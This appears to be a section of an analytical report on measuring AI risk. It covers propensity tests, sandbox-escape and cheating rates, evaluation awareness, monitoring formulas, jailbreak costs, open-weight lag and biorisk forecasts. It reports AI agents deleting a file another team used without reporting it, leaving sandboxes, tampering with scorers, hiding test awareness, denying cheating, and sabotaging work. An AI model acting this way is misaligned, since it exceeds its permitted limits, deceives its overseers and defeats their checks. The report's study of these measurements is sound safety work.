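Evaluators who test a capability ask for the dangerous act directly and give the model all the help they can. One success in ten attempts is enough to show that it has the skill. In a propensity test they set an ordinary task that leaves an opportunity to misbehave, and they don't ask the model to take it. The result is a rate:

$$\text{propensity} = \frac{\text{runs in which the model misbehaved}}{\text{runs in which it had the opportunity}}$$

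*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an example from the safety-testing company Gray Swan. An agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Deleting a file takes no special skill, so the test was whether the agent would delete that one.

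A model may have a low rate of misbehaviour because it is weak, not because it is well behaved. It may overlook an opportunity to misbehave, or try and fail, which some tests count as safe.

### Sandbox escapes and cheating

Anthropic tests whether its models stay inside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. For one test, it deliberately weakened the sandbox and counted the scenarios in which a model used credentials (such as passwords) or files from outside. Pogorelec (2026) reported the results in November in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

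Gray Swan uses a broader definition of cheating, which includes tampering with the program that scores the agent, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. The rates below come from the company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which launched on 1 December with cheating results for 20 models.

| Test | Model | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
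| Weakened sandbox | Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Weakened sandbox | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Weakened sandbox | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
| Cheating | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Cheating | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Cheating | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Cheating | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Cheating | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The drop from 39% to about 3% is too large to be due to chance in a test of any reasonable size. The gap between 3.3% and 3.1% is too small to interpret, since evaluators would need roughly 120,000 scenarios per model to detect it reliably.

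Gray Swan's test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and the company runs each variant of a scenario five times. That makes at least 125 runs per model, and probably more, because 62.8% of 125 is not a whole number. The published figure is an average over scenarios, so it can hide a high rate of cheating in one of them. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%, but 20% is the relevant figure for someone who plans to use the model for that kind of task.

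Claude Mythos 5.2 is also better at hacking. Pogorelec reports that it rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5, and an engineer at Mozilla said it roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 in searches for new flaws. Although its skills are more dangerous, it left its sandbox far less often than Mythos 5 did. In the five-part formula for catastrophic risk, capability rose while willingness apparently fell, and tracking capability alone would have missed the apparent drop in willingness.

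Heavier use could still cancel out the lower rate, and each escape might do more damage because the model is more skilled.

Whether a newer model behaves better or worse than an older one can also depend on the test. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of Anthropic's April system card for Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated in 3.8% of tasks on a computer's graphical interface when its instructions warned against hacking, while the older Opus 4.6 cheated in 31.6%. But UK AISI found Mythos Preview about twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue an act of sabotage already under way. The sabotage result is arguably more worrying for loss of control.

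Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees, but complains that the company's risk ratings ultimately rest on impressions and that it does not clearly state which result would have changed them.

### Better behaviour or better guesses

A model that recognises a test may behave well only for as long as the test lasts. Let $a$ be the share of runs in which it recognises the test. The measured rate is then

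$$r = a\,r_{\text{aware}} + (1-a)\,r_{\text{unaware}}$$

The rate that matters outside the laboratory is usually $r_{\text{unaware}}$. In the worst case, models always behave well when they recognise a test, Mythos 5 never recognised one, and behaviour in unrecognised situations has not improved. Mythos 5.2 would then have to recognise 92% of the scenarios to bring the measured rate down from 39% to 3.1%.

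A figure of 92% is more plausible than it sounds, because AISI reported in December that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Those were different tests, though, and a model that considers the possibility may still dismiss it or behave the same either way. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion of being in a test than other recent Claude models did, which according to Anthropic makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

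The results for Opus 5.5 are the best public evidence that much of the improvement is real. Opus 5.5 presumably said less often than Mythos 5.2 that it suspected a test, yet it left the sandbox at almost the same rate. If such suspicion explained most of the improvement, Opus 5.5 should have left the sandbox noticeably more often.

But models don't always voice their suspicions, as Anthropic acknowledged about Mythos 5 in June. Researchers can look for silent suspicion in a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. *Evaluation Awareness*, another summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, reports that this method found silent suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from the company's main behavioural tests. Voiced suspicion had risen by about 30% since Opus 4.6, but mainly because Mythos Preview refused more often and phrased its refusals differently.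 A count of suspicious remarks can therefore rise with little change in how the model reasons about tests.

The clearest cases of a model suspecting a test came in the most extreme scenarios, such as one in which evaluators told the model that a misaligned AI had stolen it. This makes the tests less useful for predicting a catastrophe, because those that most resemble one are also the easiest to recognise. AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 tried to sabotage safety research on its own initiative, but it could not rule out test awareness as the reason.

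Suspecting a test could also make a model behave worse, if it concludes that nobody real will get hurt, as Claude may have done in Anthropic's four incidents. AISI checked this explanation for its July incident by replaying the scenario with Mythos 5. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay but also said more often that they were in a test, so, as with the sandbox results, it is unclear whether they attacked less because they suspected a test.

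Data from real use would help, because there is no test for the model to recognise. Anthropic reports that one group of unwanted actions by Mythos 5.1 appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the completions (single responses) that it monitored. This rate can't be compared directly with a sandbox rate of 3.1%. An agent may produce hundreds of completions in one task, and if 0.01% of completions included such an action, a set of 500 independent completions would include at least one about 5% of the time. Most ordinary tasks also give the model no reason to take such actions, and monitoring can miss some of them when they occur.

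Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that test awareness may be more common than the company believes and that propensities might change suddenly with scale. The second limitation reduces how much warning these tests can give. Time horizons have grown steadily enough to extrapolate, but the sandbox rates have not been predictable in this way, falling by more than 90% between two models released five months apart. Evaluators have to test each new model because a good result for one is weak evidence about the next.

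### An audit of four safety tests

Even when a model doesn't suspect it is being tested, the results are useful only if the test measures what it is meant to measure. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many AI safety tests rose along with general capability. They used the term "safetywashing" for developers presenting such gains as progress on safety. A more capable model will also answer more ethics questions correctly, but that is little evidence of how it will act.

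Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, brought this question to tests of agents in July 2026. They ran four benchmarks on up to 22 models from nine developers, all released in 2024 or 2025:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Models with usable results |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Decide whether 571 records of agents' actions are safe or unsafe | 21 |
| InjecAgent | Ignore malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads | 22 |
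| AgentHarm | Refuse 44 kinds of harmful task | 19 |
| AgentDojo | Do useful work while resisting hidden instructions | 5 |

The audit also measured each model's general knowledge with two standard question sets, MMLU and GPQA. It then compared the safety scores with results from three other tests, which measured how well each model completed 40 customer-service tasks, avoided blackmail and leaking in 100 decisions in fictional scenarios, and resisted 50 forbidden requests disguised using three known jailbreaks.

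The next table gives rank correlations, which are +1 if two tests put the models in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed, and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. All except those in the first row are adjusted for general knowledge. A positive number means that models with better scores on the benchmark tended to get better results. R-Judge appears twice because Wang and colleagues scored it in two ways.

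| Score | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge, safe records recognised | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| R-Judge, average over safe and unsafe records | +0.19 | +0.04 | −0.20 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

Only AgentHarm clearly predicted a separate safety result. The 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97, so the relationship could be weak or very strong. The relationship is also less impressive than it looks, because both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. AgentHarm was a poor predictor of blackmail, which a model chooses without being asked and which is closer to what people fear in a loss of control.

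The extent of safetywashing in R-Judge depended on how it was scored. The average over safe and unsafe records correlated with MMLU at +0.71, while the share of safe records recognised correlated at only +0.16. R-Judge's official score has a different flaw, since a program that always answered "unsafe" would get 0.69 out of 1. That would beat five of the 21 models, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

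Which models looked safest also depended on the test. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with one of the lowest GPQA scores, had the best AgentHarm result of the 18 models that completed the first three benchmarks. But it was the worst at recognising safe actions in R-Judge and nearly the worst at resisting hidden instructions. AgentHarm is one of the tests that count a failed harmful attempt as safe, so incompetence may explain part of the model's good result.

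The correlation of −0.44 in the first row suggests that more knowledgeable models blackmailed and leaked more, which would support the fear that danger grows with capability. But it shrank to −0.16 when the audit expanded to 40 models, and was +0.07 among the 19 added models, though the change could be chance. Models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety between developers, as they do in Gray Swan's results, where OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest cheating rates. Training choices could plausibly explain these differences, but the audit can't establish the cause.

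A small sample misled the auditors at first. They saw an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was +0.02 once they had tested 18. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from these 18 would have shown a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

Wang and colleagues describe all their analyses as exploratory, because they planned later stages after seeing earlier results. They ran each model once per benchmark, and for task success they could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or stronger, so there may be real relationships behind several of the small correlations in the table. None of the outcomes was real-world harm. The audit gives good reason not to substitute one safety score for another, but it can't show which scores would have predicted the incidents of 2026.

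### What the tests showed before July

An early warning came in June, about six weeks before AISI's hacking challenge went wrong, when Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated awareness that these actions crossed a line. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the model took similar actions against real people and organisations during the challenge.

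The same June assessment judged Mythos 5 better behaved than models from other developers. In AISI's challenge, however, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved far less often than Mythos 5. One challenge isn't enough to show which model is safer, and Anthropic's comparison may not have included GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, anyone who used the June results to choose the safer model for that challenge would have chosen badly. The 39% sandbox rate would have been a much clearer warning, but it became public only in November.

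Cheating has a more direct link to the breach of Hugging Face. METR found that the attack grew out of the agents' joint efforts to fool the automated scorer of their hacking test, which is the kind of behaviour that Gray Swan counts. This fits the headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. But *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 22 July that all five models in an AISI study had cheated on cyber tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. If every model cheats, the presence of cheating can't show which one will cause an incident, so a useful indicator has to measure how often each model cheats.

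To find out whether it does, researchers would have to record each model's rate before release, then count serious incidents and opportunities for them in the same way for every model. The counting is difficult. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a fourth, from January, because it left out a set of relevant transcripts. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A before-and-after comparison made in July would have missed the earliest incident, and other developers may not have searched as thoroughly.

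A study would also need about 30 models to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between test rates and incident rates. AISI's challenge, the closest to a fair comparison so far, had only seven. Stix and colleagues think the role of capabilities and propensities in loss of control is too poorly understood to be the main basis for preparation. They would focus on where companies deploy an AI system, what it can access and what it has permission to do, all of which people can limit without knowing how the system would behave.

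Researchers could compare Gray Swan's December rates with data on serious incidents. The company keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for developers to train models on them, and the highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. If cheating on ordinary tasks predicts serious incidents, agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash should cause more of them per opportunity than agents running on GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers would have to account for skill, because a less capable agent might attempt more break-ins but succeed at fewer.

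## Measures of the state of safeguards

An agent that often cheats does little damage if a monitor stops it in time, and a model with dangerous knowledge is less of a threat if it reliably refuses to share it. Developers can also improve safeguards without waiting for a new model. But much of what companies publish about their safeguards describes promises and procedures, which are weak evidence of how well the safeguards would withstand a determined attacker.

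### Promise, practice and performance

A safeguard can be measured at three levels. A policy measure shows that a rule exists, an implementation measure shows that staff follow it, and a performance measure shows how well the safeguard works in tests. The table applies these levels to the monitoring of a developer's own AI agents.

| Level | Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The company has promised to monitor its agents | Nobody may have built the monitor |
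| Implementation | Share of the agents' activity that the monitor reviews | The monitor may overlook what it reviews |
| Performance | Share of planted misbehaviour that gets stopped in time | Planted cases may be easier to catch than real ones |

Policy and implementation measures can easily become measures of activity. A company can double its pages of safety commitments in a week, or double the number of transcripts its monitor reviews by running twice as many agents, without making an escape less likely to succeed.

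Suppose a monitor reviews a share $c$ of what agents do and notices a share $d$ of the misbehaviour in it, and staff then stop a share $s$ of the noticed cases in time. The share of all misbehaviour that they stop is

$$P(\text{stopped}) = c \times d \times s$$

A developer can review more of its agents' activity than another developer does and still stop less misbehaviour. In a hypothetical example, one developer reviews 99% of activity, its monitor flags half of the misbehaviour in that activity, and staff stop 60% of the flagged cases in time. A second developer reviews only 80% of activity, but its monitor flags 80% of the misbehaviour there and staff stop 80% of the flagged cases in time. The first developer stops about 30% of all misbehaviour, compared with 51% for the second.

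The share of internal use that a company monitors is also misleading if the danger is in the unmonitored part. A monitor that covered everything OpenAI's staff did with agents, but no training runs, could have had high coverage and still missed the escape in May. A coverage figure would not have shown that staff were slow to stop the September escape after monitoring had flagged it.

Monitoring can become less effective over time, even at full coverage. Developers typically have one AI agent check another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this checking possible are weakening. In the formula, $d$ can fall while $c$ stays at 100%, so a developer has to repeat its performance tests with each new model.

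### How much effort it takes to defeat a model's protections

The best data on how well safeguards work concern protections against misuse, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests and filtering out harmful answers. A jailbreak is a way past these protections, and a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests. UK AISI reported in the first edition of its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. It therefore compares systems by how much work its experts need to find one.

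AISI compared protections against biological misuse in two leading AI systems released six months apart. Experts took 10 minutes to defeat the earlier system's protections, using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours to defeat the later system's, which required a new attack. AISI attributes the increase to extra layers of protection and faster repair of known jailbreaks.

A different pair of systems might have shown no progress, because protection varies widely. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a summary of a talk by an AISI researcher, reports that it took five hours to defeat biological protections but 10 minutes to defeat protections against other kinds of harmful request. AISI also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems. Developers appear to have strengthened the protections they worked on hardest and left others weak, so a seven-hour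 result for biology is not evidence that protections against cyberattacks are strong.

More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. When AISI compared models' scores on a general science test with their resistance to attack, capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance ($R^2$ = 0.097). Resistance to attack is a more useful indicator as a result, because it provides information that capability scores do not. Many of the safety benchmarks that critics accuse of safetywashing lack this independence from capability scores.

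Expert hours are an imperfect measure of danger. A jailbroken model may give answers that are wrong or too technical for a novice. UK AISI also expects a novice to take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. But once someone shares a working jailbreak, others can use it without spending seven hours finding it. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the search, the cost of computing may matter more than hours of skilled work.

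*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, measures a model's safeguards by how much money an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or hacking. FAR.AI estimated this amount for four models by running the same automated attacks on each.

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
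|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Above $14,000 (none found) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Above $14,000 (none found) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |

The $14,000 figure is a lower bound. It applies only to the attacks that FAR.AI tried, and FAR.AI deliberately left some out. For some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as the low-effort approach used for the headline figures. FAR.AI therefore calls its results a floor and does not certify any model as secure.

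An attacker can choose which model to use, so the average cost of a jailbreak across the four models would be a poor measure of public safety. Even if Anthropic doubled the cost of jailbreaking Claude, someone who could get the same help from Grok would still pay $58. Regulators could instead track the cost of the cheapest jailbreak among all models above a given level of capability, which would rise only when the developer with the weakest safeguards improved them.

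Repair time matters as well. If developers need $r$ days on average to fix a jailbreak, and attackers then need $g$ days to find the next one, the share of time during which a working jailbreak exists is

$$u = \frac{r}{g + r}$$

Suppose, with invented values, that attackers need $g = 60$ days to find a jailbreak and the developer needs $r = 20$ days to fix it. A jailbreak then exists 25% of the time. Doubling the time attackers need reduces this to 14%, while cutting the repair time to three days reduces it to 5%. A developer that reports only how hard its model is to jailbreak omits the repair time, which is also needed to calculate these percentages.

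A real repair in June took longer than three days. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 on 12 June because of a jailbreak that affected its hacking safeguards. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after dealing with the problem. FAR.AI's good result for the same model came out four weeks later. Someone who looked only at the June jailbreak would have formed a very different view of the model's safeguards from someone who looked only at the July test.

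### Protecting the weights from theft

Refusals and filters work only while the developer controls the model's weights. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its filters and train it to stop refusing. In 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND proposed five levels of security for weights, ranging from one that can stop amateurs to one that can withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

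A developer's statement that it aims for one of these levels is a policy measure, and the share of the required controls it has installed is an implementation measure. To measure performance, the developer would have to hire a team to attempt a theft. Developers have good reason not to publish the details, which would help real thieves, but they could let an outside body confirm who the team was and how far it got.

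Such a test also goes out of date as attackers improve. A developer that passed a test against human attackers in 2025 might fail one against AI agents now, even if its security has not changed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded against AISI's Zero Energy network, but that network was undefended, and the result does not mean that a model could steal weights from a real laboratory.

### Grades for companies

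The best-known scorecard for AI developers is the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. Independent experts grade each company from A to F. They judge it in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire.

In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Five others, including xAI and Meta, received a D or D−. No company scored above a D for "existential safety", which covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI much more capable than today's.

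Such a scorecard rewards published documents. A company with good protections gets a lower grade than it deserves if it says little about them. Publishing an impressive framework may raise a company's grade before anyone has checked whether its staff follow it. Most of the index's evidence is therefore about policy, with some about implementation.

The index's grades can be roughly compared with how the companies' models performed in FAR.AI's tests. Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest grades, and their models resisted every attack seven months later. This gives the index some support, but with four companies, the same two would rank highest on both measures by chance one time in six. Google DeepMind's grade was clearly better than xAI's, yet FAR.AI could defeat both companies' models for under $300.

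The index also grades things that a jailbreak test ignores, such as protection for whistleblowers, so comparing the two is not entirely fair. Publishing a policy also has some value, because outsiders can't hold a company to a rule they have never seen. But the grades are better evidence of how openly a company commits itself than of how well it protects its models.

### How long before an unprotected equivalent appears

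Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine. The developer then can't monitor its use, ban an abusive user, repair a weakness in existing copies or withdraw the model. Users can also remove its trained refusals cheaply. Davies estimates that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Even the strongest protections on a closed model therefore only delay misuse until someone releases an open model with the same abilities.

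Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, a safeguard that could in principle survive the model's release. UK AISI tested this approach on open-weight protein models in October 2026. The filtering worked and left other abilities largely intact, but its effect did not necessarily last after further training.

The lag between closed models and their open equivalents indicates how long defenders have before a dangerous ability becomes available without safeguards. Few other indicators of AI risk give such a definite lead time. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and the lag is four months, defenders should expect an unprotected version around May.

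*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest estimate, based on an index of general ability. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The 93-day lag includes 29 days that passed after Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. The model was 64 days behind at release, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The 64 days are more relevant for the countdown, because that is how long it took an open model to reach that level of ability.

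Most other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI calculated that open models' general capabilities have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) applied METR's time-horizon data and found that open models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for models released in most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* based its estimate on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

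| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Epoch AI | General | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Separate hacking skills | 4 months |
| AISI | Attacks on whole simulated networks | Nearly 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, combined index | 6 to 7 months |

A general index seems to understate the lag in hacking. By Raschka's measure, the earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release. But The Decoder reported that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks when the British and American governments' testing institutes examined it together. CAISI, the American institute, had reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2, which was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block any offensive work,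 so only its weaker ability limited misuse.

If AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months holds for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November, an open model would match it roughly between March and June 2027. The true lag may be a little shorter, because AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models. AISI also warned that open developers might not match the recent jumps in hacking ability as quickly as they matched earlier progress. None of these estimates covers biology.

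It is also unclear whether the lag between open and closed models is shrinking. Mozilla estimated that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But METR's November update put the doubling time of the leading models at about 3.6 months. At that rate, closed models' lead is growing, and a four-month lag is also a bigger difference in ability than it used to be.

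The open version is usually cheaper to run as well. AISI estimated that an attempt on The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5, which got about as far. More people can therefore afford an ability by the time it becomes available without safeguards.

### Society's defences

Once an unprotected model is available, safety depends more on how exposed its potential victims are. In cybersecurity, the main measure is how quickly organisations repair known flaws. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies that AI is shrinking the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. Repair speed is therefore informative only when compared with the speed of attack. A company that always installs fixes within two weeks is reasonably safe if attackers need a month to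 exploit a flaw, but not if they need two days.

An average can also obscure the servers that matter most, which are those left unrepaired the longest. Suppose that each week, the owners of half the servers still at risk install a fix. The median delay is one week, but out of a million servers, 62,500 are still open to attack after four weeks, and an automated attacker can search for them. The share of systems still unrepaired after 30 days would be a better indicator than the median.

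Some attacks come before any repair is possible, as the first attempts to exploit the PHP flaws did. An organisation then depends on its ability to detect an intruder and restore its systems, which a drill would measure better than a record of installed fixes.

Screening synthetic DNA orders is one of the few barriers on the biological pathway that lie outside the AI companies. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous pathogen. The number of companies that have promised to do this is a measure of policy, and the share of orders they check is a measure of implementation. Measuring performance requires placing test orders to see whether the screening catches them.

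Researchers at MIT tested the screening at 38 DNA synthesis companies and reported in 2024 that 36 had shipped material that effective screening should have stopped. The companies may have improved since, and shipping part of a sequence is still far from enabling an attack. But the result shows that counting companies' promises to screen is a poor measure of whether their screening works. Repeating the test every year would show a trend and cost very little compared with most biological defences.

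### A test of control indicators in simulated hospitals

Almost nobody has checked whether good scores on safeguard measures are followed by fewer incidents. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) checks this in a simulation of AI agents at three invented healthcare organisations, one small, one medium and one large, over six months. Problems occurred at random each month. An average agent had, for example, an 8% monthly chance of drifting outside its approved role and a 5% chance of losing the employee responsible for it.

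Prakash and colleagues tested two of the simulation's seven indicators as early warnings. One was the share of "orphan" agents, which run without an active owner or approval, and the other was the share of agents operating outside their approved settings. Both resemble the key control indicators that a risk manager would watch. The researchers checked whether, when the organisation had no system for governing its agents, a high value in one month was followed by more incidents per agent in the next.

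| Organisation | Agents at the start | Correlation with next month's incident rate |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 4 | +0.42 to +0.43 |
| Medium | 10 | +0.59 to +0.60 |
| Large | 22 | −0.47 to −0.48 |

The indicators gave a moderately useful warning of incidents in the small and medium organisations, but in the large one they tended to signal more incidents when the rate was lower. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the incident rate in the large organisation had reached a ceiling while the number of neglected agents kept growing. They conclude that the indicators are better for describing a large organisation's current state than for predicting its future.

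The positive results may be weaker evidence than they appear, because the signs in the table could reflect little more than whether incidents were rising or falling overall. In the simulation, ownership of agents gets worse over time when nobody governs them. Any two quantities that both rise over six months will be correlated, even if neither affects the other, and the correlation will be negative if one falls instead. A stronger test would be to compare many similar organisations in the same month and check whether those with more orphan agents had more incidents the following month.

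The simulation shows that an indicator can change direction with the size of the organisation, even when the same basic event rates apply everywhere. This is a good reason to set different warning thresholds for a company with 20 agents and one with 20,000. But Prakash and colleagues chose the event rates themselves because no suitable data existed, so the correlations reflect their assumptions and are not evidence of how incidents in real hospitals behave.

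In the simulated medium organisation, the full set of controls led to 0.111 incidents per agent per month when staff adopted them on schedule. When adoption stalled partway, the rate was 0.186, or 68% higher, although the written policy was the same. The simulation assumed that partly adopted controls catch fewer problems, so this result illustrates the gap between policy and implementation but doesn't measure it.

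Prakash and colleagues propose pilots in healthcare organisations to replace their assumptions with observed rates. A hospital group with several dozen sites could start with records that a careful operator should keep anyway: which agents have an owner, which no longer match their approved settings, and what incidents occurred the following month.

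## Expert forecasts and models that combine indicators

Each indicator discussed so far bears on only one or two of the five parts of catastrophic risk, but a government deciding whether to restrict a model has to weigh all five. Some researchers ask experts for an overall probability of catastrophe, while others estimate each part separately and multiply the estimates. Both methods depend on judgement where measurements are missing.

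### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The most detailed forecasts concern biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records between December 2024 and February 2025. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without conditions and then under various assumptions about AI and safeguards.

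| Assumption | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with protection against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The median expert thus thought that AI could make such an epidemic about five times as likely, and that safeguards could remove roughly nine-tenths of the increase. The estimate for safeguards assumes that they work. Almost every DNA company in the MIT test shipped material it should have stopped, so a law requiring screening might achieve much less.

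The forecast for the written test is higher than the one for practical help, which is odd because AI that enables half of all beginners to complete the laboratory work seems more dangerous than AI that answers questions well. The difference may be noise, or the experts may have thought that a model with such knowledge would also help trained people.

Most participants thought AI would not reach the first of these abilities, matching the best virologists, until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

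By the experts' own reasoning, the forecast for 2028 should then have risen towards 1.5%. Later in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of 77 people almost the same question, and the median was still 0.3%, even though the question now also covered outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. A government that had planned to act once the median reached 1% would not yet have acted. This was a different panel, and its members may have given developers credit for new safeguards. But people may also predict that an event would alarm them and then not be alarmed when it happens.

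### Forecasts with known results

The panel of 77 also predicted the results of Active Site's laboratory trial before publication. The table shows the median forecasts of how many novices would complete all the core tasks.

| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 8% | 16% |
| Whole panel, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
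| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The panel expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no detectable benefit. Superforecasters came closest and virologists were furthest off, although the groups were so small that these differences could be due to chance.

These forecasters overestimated how much AI would help beginners, whereas the earlier participants had underestimated how soon it would match virologists on a test. Cotra's forecast of time horizons for 2026 was also too low. People may tend to underestimate how well AI will do on tests and overestimate how much its knowledge will help a beginner. Three examples are not enough to establish that, but if it is true, correcting for only one error would make forecasts of harm worse.

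The panel has since made predictions that repeating the trial could test. Its median forecast is that 7% of novices would succeed using 2026 AI models, and 11% using 2030 models.

### Why a good record on AI may not carry over to catastrophe

Forecasters who have predicted AI's abilities well deserve some trust when they predict future ones. But a catastrophe also depends on how many people would attempt one, whether safeguards hold and how well society responds, and a forecaster can know a lot about AI benchmarks without knowing much about any of these.

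In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the 15 forecasters who best predicted the trial's results gave a median probability of 0.18% for an outbreak in 2028, against 0.3% for the whole panel. That difference is small compared with the disagreement within the panel, where the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey after learning the results, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their median fell only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%.

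Long-range forecasts differ even more. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) examines forecasts of whether a genetically engineered pandemic will kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median expert on biological risk put the chance at 10.25%. About nine in ten superforecasters gave a lower figure, and about one in ten gave practically zero.

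Events will not settle such disagreements soon. If one forecaster puts the annual risk at 0.3% and another at 1.5%, the evidence would favour the lower figure by 20 to 1 only after about 250 years without an epidemic of this kind.

A forecast can be impossible to learn from even after its deadline has passed. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) mentions a 2005 survey in which experts saw a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear terrorist attack within five years. Insurgents in Iraq set off bombs containing chlorine in 2007, so whether the forecast event happened depends on what counts as an attack. The forecast's Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is 0.25 either way, because it squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

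### How much risk to accept, and what follows for safeguards

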